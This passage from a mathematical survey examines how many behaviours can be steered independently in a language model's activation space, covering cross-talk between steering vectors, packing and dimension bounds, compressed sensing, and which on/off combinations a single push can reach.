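The models fell into two classes. In the first, ε was above 0.2 and the mean cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so the embeddings were not close to orthogonal. Most of these models were small, and nearly all used the same matrix for the embeddings and the output vectors used to score the next token. In the second class, ε was below 0.1 (for example, 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B). Guha estimated the number of available directions only for this class.

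With the constant 8, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula gives just 8 directions for Llama 2 7B. Guha then fitted the constant to simulated random vectors and got 277, still far short of the model's 32,000 tokens. From this Guha concluded that training packs vectors more tightly than chance does, and tried to imitate it. Starting from random vectors, an optimiser reduced a penalty dominated by the largest cosines, for 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The formula that fitted the results best was

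k ≤ d·exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.293,

where k is the number of vectors. Here too the number of vectors matters only relative to d, as in Jain's error term. A version with four fitted constants gives 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. For the six models in the second class with d = 4,096, the estimates run from 1.8 million (Qwen 3 235B) to 133 million (Mistral 7B). All of them exceed the million behaviours of the running example.

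### Problems with the estimate

The formula was fitted to maximum cosines, but some pairs exceed the cut-off μ + 2σ. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of pairs do, which is some 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens. For random vectors, the cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so the cut-off is 2/√d. With that ε, the formula gives 22 directions per dimension, or about 90,000 for d = 4,096, whether the sample contains a thousand vectors or a billion.

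The same mismatch undermines the claim that trained embeddings pack better than random ones. The figure of 277 is the number of random vectors whose largest cosine is 0.0645. For 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.09, but the μ + 2σ of those cosines is only 0.031. By μ + 2σ, the measure Guha uses, the embeddings of Llama 2 7B are further from orthogonal than random vectors.

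The estimate of 40 million also relies on a long extrapolation, since Guha optimised at most 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The two versions of the formula fit the simulations about equally well, with average errors of 7.9% and 5.4%, but for Llama 2 7B the simpler one gives about 2 billion directions instead of 40 million. Guha also calculates that at d = 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by almost a million, and therefore recommends using the figures only to compare models.

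Guha's formula describes what one optimiser found and is not an upper bound, although Guha calls it one. At ε = 1/64 and d = 4,096, both versions of the formula give about 9,000 directions, but the Kerdock construction has 8.4 million. With a different optimiser, Luisto reached a largest cosine of 0.0525 for 8,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, compared with about 0.12 for random vectors and about 0.03 from Guha's formula.

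The step from embeddings to features is even weaker. Suppose "animal", "feline" and "canine" are perpendicular features, the embedding of "cat" is an equal mix of the first two, and that of "dog" is an equal mix of the first and third. The two embeddings then have a cosine of 0.5, although the features don't overlap. Such shared features may well be common. Luisto found positive average cosines in the embeddings of all 13 models examined, from 0.02 to 0.53, and suggests that embeddings are combinations of a smaller set of main directions. If so, a high ε may reflect what the tokens have in common rather than how much interference the model tolerates.

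Embeddings are also at the model's input, whereas people usually steer in the middle layers. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's input and output vectors were largely orthogonal, so the geometry changes between input and output. Guha treats the link between embeddings and features as a hypothesis and proposes measuring the overlaps in the middle layers as the most direct test. Even that test would not measure cross-talk between behaviours, which depends on the angles between steering vectors and readout directions.

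The 40 million should therefore not be read as a number of features or steerable behaviours. The mathematics of packing supports the more limited claim that 4,096 dimensions have room for a million directions with very small overlaps.

### One behaviour at a time

If a model's readout directions for a million behaviours were arranged like the Kerdock vectors, a push of length 1 along any one of them would change the corresponding behaviour by 1 and every other by at most 0.0156. Any single behaviour could then be steered with little effect on the others. Random readout directions would also allow this, but the other behaviours could change by up to about 0.11.

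But training determines the readout directions, not the person steering, and related behaviours may well have similar ones. In the earlier example, the readouts for politeness and formality are 5 degrees apart, which gives them a cosine of 0.996. Having unused directions elsewhere in the 4,096-dimensional space does not make these two any less similar.

Side effects that are small for each behaviour can still be large in total. By the Welch argument, the squared cross-talk of a steering vector, summed over a million behaviours, averages at least 243 times the square of its intended effect. Someone who steers a model to be terser and checks ten other behaviours may never notice changes of one or two percent, but no choice of directions keeps the total change across the other 999,999 behaviours small.

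The count also assumes that only one steering vector is in use, since the side effects of several can add up. Exact, independent control is still limited to at most d behaviours, however many nearly orthogonal directions there are.

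## How cross-talk accumulates when several steering vectors are added

Adding k steering vectors at once gives each readout cross-talk from all of them. The total grows in proportion to k if the contributions all have the same sign, but only in proportion to √k if their signs are random, because most of the contributions then cancel. With a million random readout directions in 4,096 dimensions, any 4 behaviours can be switched on together without error, as can most combinations of about 37.

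Suppose each behaviour has one fixed steering vector a_j, scaled so that b_j·a_j = 1. The person picks k behaviours and adds their vectors with strengths z_j between −1 and 1. The readout of behaviour i then changes by z_i + e_i, where z_i is zero for an inactive behaviour and

e_i = the sum of C_ij z_j over all active behaviours j other than i.

This e_i is the accumulated cross-talk. It has k terms for an inactive behaviour and k − 1 for an active one.

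### When all the overlaps line up

Let ε be the size of the largest cross-talk entry. No term of e_i exceeds ε in size, so |e_i| ≤ kε. For on/off behaviours, give every active behaviour strength 1 and count a behaviour as present when its readout exceeds 1/2. Inactive readouts reach at most kε, and active ones stay at or above 1 − (k − 1)ε. Every combination therefore comes out right if

kε ≤ 1/2, or k ≤ 1/(2ε).

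For a million random directions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, which gives k = 4. The Kerdock directions from the previous section have overlaps of at most 1/64, which gives k = 32. By this argument, no other arrangement gives a larger k, because the Welch bound implies that the largest overlap, ε, is at least 0.0156.

The figure of 4 is somewhat pessimistic, since very few pairs overlap by as much as 0.11. For a typical behaviour, the absolute values of the seven largest cross-talk entries add up to about 0.51. Seven vectors would therefore push that behaviour past 1/2 only if they were almost exactly those seven, with matching signs, out of about 2 × 10^38 possible sets.

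### When the signs are random

Accidental overlaps mostly cancel. If the readout directions are random and each is also its own steering vector, every C_ij averages zero and its square averages 1/d. The terms of e_i are independent once b_i is fixed, so their variances sum to at most k/d. The accumulated cross-talk therefore has a typical size of at most √(k/d), or 0.095 for k = 37.

With a million readouts, even a rare large error will occur somewhere, so the typical size is not enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, bounds the rare errors for features that a network stores and reads back, and the algebra is the same for steering:

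1. For a random cosine C, the average of C^(2r) is 1·3·…·(2r − 1) divided by d(d + 2)…(d + 2r − 2). This is at most (2r)!/(2^r r! d^r). Odd powers average zero.
2. Putting these averages into the power series of the exponential function shows that exp(λC) averages at most exp(λ²/(2d)) for every number λ.
3. Averages of independent factors multiply, so exp(λe_i) averages at most exp(λ²k/(2d)).
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that e_i reaches t is at most exp(−λt + λ²k/(2d)). The best choice, λ = dt/k, turns this into exp(−dt²/(2k)). Allowing for negative errors doubles it.
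5. Adding the bound over all n readouts gives a total failure probability of at most 2n·exp(−dt²/(2k)).

To keep this below δ, it is enough that

k ≤ dt²/(2 ln(2n/δ)).

With t = 1/2 and δ = 5%, the running example allows 29 active behaviours. The simpler estimate d/(8 ln n) gives 37. With 37, the bound in step 5 is about 2, which guarantees nothing, but it overstates the risk. If e_i follows a bell curve, a combination of 37 behaviours produces on average 0.07 readouts on the wrong side of 1/2, so about 93% of combinations have no wrong readouts. Vompa checked the bell-curve estimate with 40,000 simulated trials per setting, for up to 24 active features, 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. The estimate approached the observed failure rate as failures became rare.

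Nearly all the failures are false positives (unrequested behaviours), because 999,963 readouts have to stay below the threshold and only 37 have to stay above it. Lowering all 37 strengths from 1 to 0.83 therefore reduces the chance of any error from about 7% to under 0.1%. At a strength of about 0.8, steering 50 behaviours at once would work about 97% of the time.

| What has to come out right | Directions | Active behaviours k |
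|---|---|---|
| every combination | random | 4 |
| every combination | Kerdock | 32 |
| a combination fixed in advance, with 95% probability | random | 29 |
| most combinations (the estimate d/(8 ln n)) | random | 37 |

Arranging the directions well multiplies the worst-case figure by eight but barely changes the typical one, which depends on the root mean square of the cross-talk entries.

The estimate of 37 is also proportional to the square of the tolerance. If graded control requires all one million readouts to be within 0.1 of their targets, the number of behaviours that can be active with 95% probability of meeting that requirement falls from 29 to 1. If a typical error of 0.1 is acceptable, 41 behaviours can be active, since √(41/4,096) is about 0.1.

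When the behaviours have different strengths, the variance of e_i is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so one behaviour at strength 3 adds as much typical cross-talk as nine at strength 1. Multiplying all the strengths by the same factor leaves the ratio of signal to cross-talk unchanged.

Cross-talk is worst when each of the million behaviours has its own random target of +1 or −1. With the most even arrangement of directions, adding all the vectors gives a mean squared error of 243 per behaviour, compared with 0.996 for the best possible push. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives both errors. The best possible push uses the same vectors made 244 times shorter, which avoids the cross-talk but barely steers the behaviours.

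### Related behaviours

Cross-talk grows as √k only if the overlaps have no preferred sign. People who steer several behaviours at once often choose related ones, such as politeness, formality and patience, and these may all overlap with the readout for another behaviour, such as flattery, with the same sign. If the average overlap is c, the cross-talk contains a part kc that doesn't cancel. With c = 0.02, barely more than the typical overlap of two random directions, this part reaches 0.5 for 25 vectors, while the random part is only about 0.08.

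Such overlaps can also help. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so each strengthens the readout of the other. The same overlap makes "Christmas in July" harder to represent. In steering, overlap between the politeness and formality directions helps when someone wants to increase both, but interferes when they want more of one and less of the other.

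### How many dimensions every combination needs

Garg and colleagues determined, up to logarithmic factors, how many dimensions it takes for fixed vectors to work for every combination of k behaviours. They require every readout to come within a tolerance η of its target, for all strengths between −1 and 1. This is the third of the four meanings of "independently" set out at the start. They prove that a constant times k² log n/η² dimensions is enough and that, for fixed η, at least a constant times

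(k²/log k)·log(n/k)

is necessary.

The proof that on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough uses random directions, each serving as both steering vector and readout. As in the previous section, d = 4 ln n/ε² dimensions are enough for some draw to keep every overlap below ε. Setting ε = η/k keeps the accumulated cross-talk below η, so d = 4k² ln n/η² dimensions are enough. For a million behaviours and η = 1/2, this is about 3,500 dimensions for k = 4, 5,500 for k = 5 and 300,000 for k = 37, so the limit for d = 4,096 is again k = 4.

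The lower bound is harder to prove because a different choice of steering vectors might avoid the problem. As the "cat" and "happy" example showed, steering vectors can overlap heavily and still not interfere. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the cross-talk matrix C, whatever vectors produced it:

1. Call a pair of behaviours interfering if the cross-talk between them exceeds η/k in size in at least one direction. No readout can receive cross-talk of that size from 2k other behaviours. At least k of the 2k entries would have the same sign, and switching on those k behaviours would produce an error above η.
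2. Take any r behaviours. Their part of C has rank at most d and entries of at least 1 − η on the diagonal. If d is too small, Alon's theorem on perturbed identity matrices implies that some entry off the diagonal exceeds η/k. Every group of r behaviours then contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each behaviour and a line for each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without containing r mutually connected points, implies that a graph with a line in every group of r points has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines.
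4. Some readout therefore receives at least n/(2r) − 1/2 large entries. For r = n/(4k + 1) this equals 2k, which contradicts step 1.

Applying Alon's theorem to the whole matrix would give only one interfering pair and a bound that grows like log n, independent of k. Turán's theorem gives the many interfering pairs that must share one readout.

The theorem requires η to exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√n. With a million behaviours and η = 1/2, this condition holds up to k = 36. Like Alon's theorem, the theorem gives no numerical limit for 4,096 dimensions. But it shows that if every combination has to work, steering twice as many behaviours at once takes about four times as many dimensions, and better steering vectors cannot remove this roughly quadratic growth.

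The factor 1/log k in the lower bound can't be dropped altogether. Kerdock directions in d dimensions support k = √d/2, so 4k² dimensions are enough for n ≈ 8k⁴ behaviours. For this n, a lower bound proportional to k² log n would exceed 4k² when k is large.

This result is compatible with the typical-case estimate, where d grows in proportion to k. Vompa's guarantee covers a combination fixed before anyone draws the directions. Averaging over draws shows that most combinations work for most sets of directions. Only a tiny fraction of combinations fail, but a single failure is enough to break a guarantee for every combination.

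### On/off behaviours

Graded control is more than an on/off behaviour needs, so one might hope that thresholds would avoid the quadratic growth. Garg and colleagues show that they don't, under these conditions:

- each behaviour is either off (0) or on (1), and at most k are on at once;
- each behaviour has one fixed steering vector, one fixed readout and one fixed threshold t_i;
- for every such combination, the readout exceeds t_i exactly when behaviour i is on;
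- k is below √n, which is 1,000 in the running example.

Then d must again be at least a constant times (k²/log k)·log(n/k). The readouts may be far from 0 and 1, as long as they fall on the correct side of their thresholds.

The proof is nearly the same. After rescaling so that C_ii = 1, the threshold t_i lies between 0 and 1, because the readout is 0 with everything off and 1 with only behaviour i on. If d is too small, some readout i has 2k cross-talk entries larger than 1/(k − 1) in size, and at least k of these have the same sign. If they are positive, switching on k of those behaviours brings the readout above 1 while behaviour i is off. If they are negative, switching on k − 1 of them together with behaviour i brings the readout below 0 even though behaviour i is on. Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case, with 1/k in place of 1/(k − 1), but the negative case changes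 only the constants.

Passing each readout through a bias and an increasing activation function does not change the bound, because such a function preserves the order of the values. The same bound therefore applies to a single layer of artificial neurons, with one neuron per behaviour. The theorem does not cover decoders with several layers, or steering vectors that the person chooses separately for each combination.

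### What a nonlinear decoder could recover

A more powerful decoder can work with far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to reconstruct long lists of numbers from few measurements when most entries are zero. Its classical theorem, from 2006, concerns a list z of n numbers with at most k nonzero entries, and the vector s = Az, which is the sum of A's columns weighted by those entries. With suitable random columns, a constant times k log(n/k) dimensions is enough to recover every such list exactly. The decoder chooses the list z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those satisfying Az′ = s.

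The condition that makes this possible in principle is simple. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as a requirement that any list v with at most 2k nonzero entries keeps a minimum length,

|Av| ≥ γ|v| for some γ > 0.

Suppose two lists with k nonzero entries give the same vector s. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and A maps it to zero, so its length is zero and the lists are identical. So s determines which behaviours the person switched on, and by how much.

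For k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, k² log n ≈ 138,000 and k log(n/k) ≈ 920. A sum of 100 steering vectors may therefore contain enough information to identify the 100 behaviours even when no set of linear readouts can separate every such combination.

This helps steering only if the later layers do the decoding. Those layers respond almost linearly to small pushes, so the linear limits still apply to pushes of that size. For larger pushes, Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this kind of iterative decoding and suggests that language models may store features more densely than linear readouts can separate, but calls the connection to language models speculative.

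Vompa tested the idea on activations from Qwen3 4B by training sparse autoencoders that allowed 32 active entries. The experiment replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how much the prediction loss rose. It rose by 0.10 with a one-step encoder and by 0.04 with matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and subtracts it before picking the next. Another iterative method, which corrects all the entries together, showed no clear benefit, with increases of 0.10 to 0.13. The matching pursuit result suggests that a one-step encoder misses recoverable structure, but it doesn't show that the model's own layers recover it.

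### Features that the input already activates

The text that a steered model processes also activates features, which add their own cross-talk. To first order, this makes no difference to graded behaviours measured as changes from the unsteered model, but it matters for on/off behaviours because their threshold applies to the whole readout, cross-talk included. If the text activates k₀ features at strength 1, the limit of about 37 applies to k₀ + k.

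None of these studies measured k₀ directly. Vompa's figure of 32 active entries was a setting of the autoencoder. If 32 were the true number at d = 4,096 and all the strengths were equal, only about five of the 37 places would remain for steering. But the strengths are probably not equal, since a few entries in Vompa's language-model experiment were far larger than the rest. A feature uses up places in proportion to the square of its strength, so a single feature at five times the steering strength would use up 25 of the 37.

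The calculation could also overestimate the harm from cross-talk. Training can assign directions that interfere little to features that often occur together, or set thresholds that allow for their usual cross-talk. Steering may then cause more trouble than one would expect from the number of added vectors, because it produces combinations of features that were rare in training.

The idea that activations are sums of a few features is also a hypothesis. Peng and colleagues tested one of its consequences, that sparse autoencoders of increasing size should keep finding the same common features. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger ones, which had up to 131,072 entries. This is good evidence that those models have stable directions, but it does not show how many are active in a typical text.

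### Removing small cross-talk with thresholds

Later layers may remove small cross-talk before it does any harm. With 37 active behaviours, the squared cross-talk over all one million readouts adds up to about 9,000, compared with 37 for the intended changes. If the next layer set every readout below 1/2 to 0 and every readout above 1/2 to 1, cross-talk would remain only where it had pushed a readout across 1/2.

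The idea became well known through *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They varied how often each feature was active and how much its error counted. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, the networks represented some features in their own dimensions, represented others in shared dimensions and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

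The simplest arrangement puts two features in opposite directions along one line. When only one is active, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. An error occurs only when both are active, which happens with probability p² if each is active independently with probability p. For sparse features, p² is far below p. Without the ReLU, any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

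Training also produced the three directions at 120 degrees whose cross-talk matrix appeared at the start, along with pentagons and tetrahedra. With one of the three features active, the ReLU removes the negative cross-talk on the other two. With two active, both of their readouts fall to 1/2. With all three active, the vectors cancel, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one with no active features.

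Elhage and colleagues also tested the worst case, using small perturbations that activated many overlapping features, all pushing the same output in the same direction. With perturbations limited to a tenth of the average input's length, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. Thresholds that are adequate for accidental cross-talk can therefore fail when someone designs the input to cause it.

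Garg and colleagues later proved how the required dimension grows for linear readouts, a question the toy models had left open. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features can form clusters or circles instead of spreading apart, which limits how far the toy models' regular shapes apply to real text. They also describe a study in which prediction loss fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04), where d is the model width, close to the 1/d scaling of mean squared cross-talk. That study examined only the output layer and treated each token as a feature, so it is weak evidence about the middle layers.

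### Computing while features share dimensions

In the toy models, every feature has its own output neuron to remove cross-talk. A language model's layer has far fewer than a million neurons, so one neuron has to serve many features. The theory of computation in superposition concerns how wide a layer must be to remove cross-talk with shared neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can compute combinations such as "both behaviours are on" if every readout is within a small error of 0 or 1. If the readouts are only on the correct side of a threshold, and the gap between "on" and "off" is very small, there may be no single layer that makes the combination readable by a further threshold. Cross-talk that leaves each behaviour barely on its correct side can therefore still disrupt responses that depend on two behaviours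 together.

Hänni and colleagues' construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two of them are on. The average of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are on. Other active features also trigger some of these neurons, but they add little to the average when few features are active. To stop errors from building up over many layers, they alternate these layers with error-correction layers, which round the readouts back towards 0 and 1. They state that a network of width d can then imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

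For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, less than the million in the running example. The required width also grows with the number of active features, k. Shi and colleagues give it as about n^(2/3)k², which is 10,000k² for a million features. They note that the argument is only a proof sketch and leaves out a small fraction of inputs.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit showed that the number of outputs a network can compute grows nearly with the square of its width. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any list of n pairwise combinations needs a width of at least about √(n log n), and √n·log n is enough. For a million outputs, these widths are roughly 3,700 and 13,800, ignoring constant factors. The construction allows at most two active inputs. Extending it to k inputs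 multiplies the resources it needs by about k·2^k, which is 64 for k = 4 and about 5 × 10^12 for k = 37. The lower bound applies to networks that must be able to compute every such list, so a network built for one fixed task may need less width.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the near-quadratic capacity to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact readouts alone can't explain the difference, since Hänni's approximate readouts also become exact after thresholding at 1/2 and the two constructions solve different tasks. Neither construction shows that a layer of 4,096 neurons could clean up a million readouts with dozens of behaviours active.

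Training can find at least small versions of such codes. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread the errors almost evenly across the features. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the other feature in every pair they tested. Sharing neurons still weakened the signal, as the outputs rose by only about 0.81 for each unit of input.

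## Which combinations of on/off behaviours one vector can produce

Choosing a new steering vector for each wanted combination can work much better than adding up fixed ones, but no choice of vectors can produce all 2^n on/off combinations of n behaviours when n > d. If at most k behaviours have to be on at once, 2k + 1 dimensions can be enough to produce every such combination, however large n is. For d = 4,096, k can be as large as 2,047, but the readouts may clear their thresholds by far too little to be useful.

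Behaviour i counts as on when the push s raises its readout past a threshold, b_i·s > t_i. The pushes with b_i·s = t_i form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and only pushes on one side of it switch the behaviour on. The n hyperplanes cut activation space into regions. All pushes within a region produce the same combination of on/off behaviours, so a combination is reachable exactly when it has a region.

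### Counting the regions

Suppose all thresholds are zero, so every hyperplane passes through the origin. In a plane the hyperplanes are lines, and three lines through one point make six regions, so one vector can produce only 6 of the 8 combinations of three behaviours. For three readout directions spaced 120 degrees apart, the missing combinations are "all on" and "all off", because the three readouts sum to zero and can't all have the same sign. Raising the thresholds to 1/2 moves the lines off the origin and creates a seventh region, a triangle around the origin in which all three behaviours are off, but "all on" is still unreachable.

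Thomas Cover published the count for any n and d in 1965. Let N(n, d) be the number of regions that n hyperplanes through the origin make in d dimensions. A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through into two. The new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the n − 1 old ones cut into N(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, one for each region that it splits. Hence

N(n, d) = N(n − 1, d) + N(n − 1, d − 1).

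One hyperplane makes two regions, and any number of hyperplanes through the origin of a line also make two. Starting from these values, the recursion gives

N(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

This holds when every d of the readout directions are linearly independent. Otherwise there are fewer regions.

Dividing the count by 2^n gives the fraction of all combinations that one vector can produce, which equals the chance that n − 1 fair coins show at most d − 1 heads. When n = 2d, the fraction is exactly one half, because 2d − 1 coins are as likely to show at most d − 1 heads as at least d. The fraction falls steeply as n passes 2d. With d = 4,096, one vector can produce 99.95% of the combinations of 7,900 behaviours, half of those of 8,192 and 0.04% of those of 8,500. For a million behaviours, it can produce roughly 2^38,370 of the 2^1,000,000 combinations.

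Thresholds therefore help someone who is content with most combinations. Between 4,096 and about 7,900 behaviours nearly every on/off list is reachable, while almost no list of exact strengths is. But they don't help someone who needs every combination. Learning theorists say that a set of behaviours is shattered if all its on/off combinations are reachable, and a set larger than d never is. If n > d, some weighted sum of the readout directions is zero,

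c_1b_1 + … + c_nb_n = 0,

with at least one weight c_i different from zero. The sum of c_i(b_i·s − t_i) over all behaviours then has the same value for every push s. Switching on the behaviours with positive weights and leaving off those with negative weights would make this sum positive, and the opposite combination would make it negative. Since the sum is constant, at least one of the two is unreachable. If all thresholds are zero, the constant is zero and neither is reachable.

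### Every combination of at most k behaviours

*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2024) studies this problem for classifiers that assign several labels to one input, such as diagnostic codes to a hospital note. The last layer of such a classifier has one vector per label and applies a label when that label's vector has a positive inner product with the input's d features. The features correspond to the push s, and the label vectors correspond to the readout directions.

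They prove that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every combination of at most k active labels, whatever the number of labels. Their construction places the n behaviours around a circle at equally spaced angles θ_i = 2π(i − 1)/n and gives them the readout directions

b_i = (1, cos θ_i, sin θ_i, cos 2θ_i, sin 2θ_i, …, cos kθ_i, sin kθ_i).

Apart from scaling, the vectors b_i are the rows of a Fourier matrix that keeps only the constant and the k lowest frequencies. The 2k + 1 entries of s are the coefficients of a wave f, and the readout of behaviour i is the height of the wave at that behaviour's angle θ_i, so b_i·s = f(θ_i).

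A suitable wave can be written down directly. To switch on the behaviours at angles φ_1, …, φ_k, take

f(θ) = −[cos δ − cos(θ − φ_1)] × … × [cos δ − cos(θ − φ_k)],

where δ is smaller than the spacing 2π/n. At the angle of any other behaviour, all k brackets are positive and f is negative. At φ_1 only the first bracket is negative, so f is positive, and the same holds at the other chosen angles. A product of k such brackets contains no frequency above k, so some push s produces it. For fewer than k behaviours one leaves out brackets.

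Grivas and colleagues instead argue by counting sign changes. In an on/off list, each active behaviour causes at most two switches between off and on, so k active behaviours cause at most 2k. A theorem of Gantmacher and Krein implies that the Fourier readouts never produce a list with more than 2k switches. Each such list is determined by its first entry and by which of the n − 1 gaps between entries contain switches. The number of lists with at most 2k switches is exactly Cover's count for 2k + 1 dimensions. Each region has its own list, so all of these lists must occur. The readouts therefore also allow some very large combinations, such as half a million neighbouring behaviours all on.

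With thresholds at zero, producing every combination of at most k active behaviours requires at least 2k + 1 dimensions, an earlier result restated in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026). In 2k dimensions, any 2k + 1 readout directions have a weighted sum equal to zero, with weights that are not all zero. Two opposite combinations of those behaviours are therefore unreachable, and one of them has at most k behaviours on. Other thresholds can reduce the required number of dimensions by at most one.

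Combinations with few behaviours on are easier to reach only if behaviours are off by default. If the readout directions are random and all thresholds are zero, each direction is as likely as its reverse, so every combination is equally likely to be reachable, whether it has three behaviours on or half a million. For a million behaviours in 4,096 dimensions, that probability is practically zero, and even "all off" almost certainly can't be reached. With positive thresholds, the push s = 0 leaves every behaviour off, and combinations with few behaviours on become easier to reach. The constant first entry of the Fourier readouts has the same effect. Positive thresholds are a reasonable assumption in steering, because most of a million candidate behaviours are absent from an unsteered model's output.

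### How narrow the regions are

With k = 1, the Fourier construction fits a million behaviours into three dimensions. If the readout directions and the push all have length 1, the best push for a single behaviour clears the thresholds by only about 5 × 10⁻¹². A reachable combination may therefore be useless in practice, because a tiny change in the push or the prompt can produce a different combination.

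The problem gets worse as k grows. Bangachev and colleagues analysed a similar 1985 construction by Alon, Frankl and Rödl, which uses ordinary polynomials instead of waves. They showed that it guarantees a margin of about (2n)^(−2k), which is less than 10^(−25,000) for n = 1,000,000 and k = 2,047.

Grivas and colleagues use determinants to explain why their regions are narrow. The columns of the Fourier matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squares of its d-by-d subdeterminants sum to 1. The number of these subdeterminants grows quickly with n, so most must be tiny. Since all rows have the same length, a tiny determinant means the d readout directions are close to linearly dependent, and the regions between their hyperplanes are thin wedges. Adding dimensions with random entries widens the regions. Every combination remains possible, because the push can be zero in the added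 dimensions.

### Unreachable combinations in trained classifiers

Grivas and colleagues also tested whether the limit affects classifiers trained in the usual way. They used three data sets: hospital notes with 8,921 possible codes, abstracts of medical papers with 20,000 subject headings, and photographs with 8,933 object labels. For each label combination in the test data, they used a linear program to search for the largest ball that fits in its region, with every feature limited to between −10,000 and 10,000. They counted the combination as reachable if the ball's radius was above 10⁻⁸. The table gives the median reachable share over three training runs.

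| Test data | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,371 hospital notes | 45% | 93% | all but one |
| 10,000 abstracts | 65% | 99.5% | all |
| 10,000 photographs | 84% | 99.97% | all |

At d = 50, more than half of the hospital notes had a combination of codes that the classifier could not output for any input, so the failures affect real records.

An output layer with fixed Fourier columns could produce every test combination, except that its narrowest version missed five from the abstracts. However, the comparison with the ordinary layer favours it, because the fixed columns add dimensions beyond the trainable ones. For the hospital notes, which have up to 80 codes each, they added 161, so even the narrowest version had 186 dimensions in total. That is close to the 200 at which the ordinary layer missed only one note. The Fourier layer's main benefit is its guarantee for untested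 combinations.

The ordinary layers did well at d = 200 because training had adjusted their label vectors to combinations like those in the test data. Training did not adjust a language model's readout directions to the combinations that a person steering it might want, particularly if the behaviours rarely occur together in text.

### The price of a margin

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived how many dimensions a margin requires. They studied search systems that represent each query and document as a vector and return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. We can apply this to steering by treating each query as a steering vector and each document as a readout direction, so the returned documents are the active behaviours.

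Let all vectors have length 1. For every set S of k behaviours there has to be a push u_S that lifts each active readout at least 2γ above each inactive one, which leaves a margin of γ on both sides of a threshold halfway between. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Take two different sets S and T. Pick a behaviour i that is only in S and a behaviour j that is only in T. Then u_S·(b_i − b_j) ≥ 2γ and u_T·(b_j − b_i) ≥ 2γ.
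2. Adding the two gives (u_S − u_T)·(b_i − b_j) ≥ 4γ. Since b_i − b_j has length at most 2, the pushes u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the pushes therefore don't overlap, and they all lie within a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
4. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d pushes.

Every set of k behaviours needs its own push, so

d ≥ ln(n choose k)/ln(1 + 1/γ).

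Weller and colleagues evaluated this for γ = 0.1:

| Behaviours n | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

These minimum dimensions grow only logarithmically with n, while the Fourier construction's 2k + 1 does not depend on n. They are lower bounds, so the number of dimensions needed may be much larger. For k = 100 and k = 1,000, no number of dimensions is sufficient, because a margin of 0.1 is impossible with so many active behaviours.

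Averaging shows why. If u_S lifts every active readout 2γ above every inactive one, the mean of the active readout directions must be at least 2γ away from the mean of the inactive ones. But when n is much larger than k and one picks the k behaviours at random, the typical distance between these means is at most about 1/√k, because the differences between unit vectors average out. Some sets must therefore have

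γ ≤ 1/(2√k), approximately.

Bangachev and colleagues prove this limit in a different way and show that it can be reached with enough dimensions. If all n readout directions are perpendicular and the push is the sum of the k active ones divided by √k, the active readouts are 1/√k and the inactive ones are 0. A threshold halfway between them gives a margin of 1/(2√k), which is the largest possible in any dimension. A margin of 0.1 is therefore possible only up to k = 25. The best margin is 0.05 for k = 100 and 0.011 for k = 2,047.

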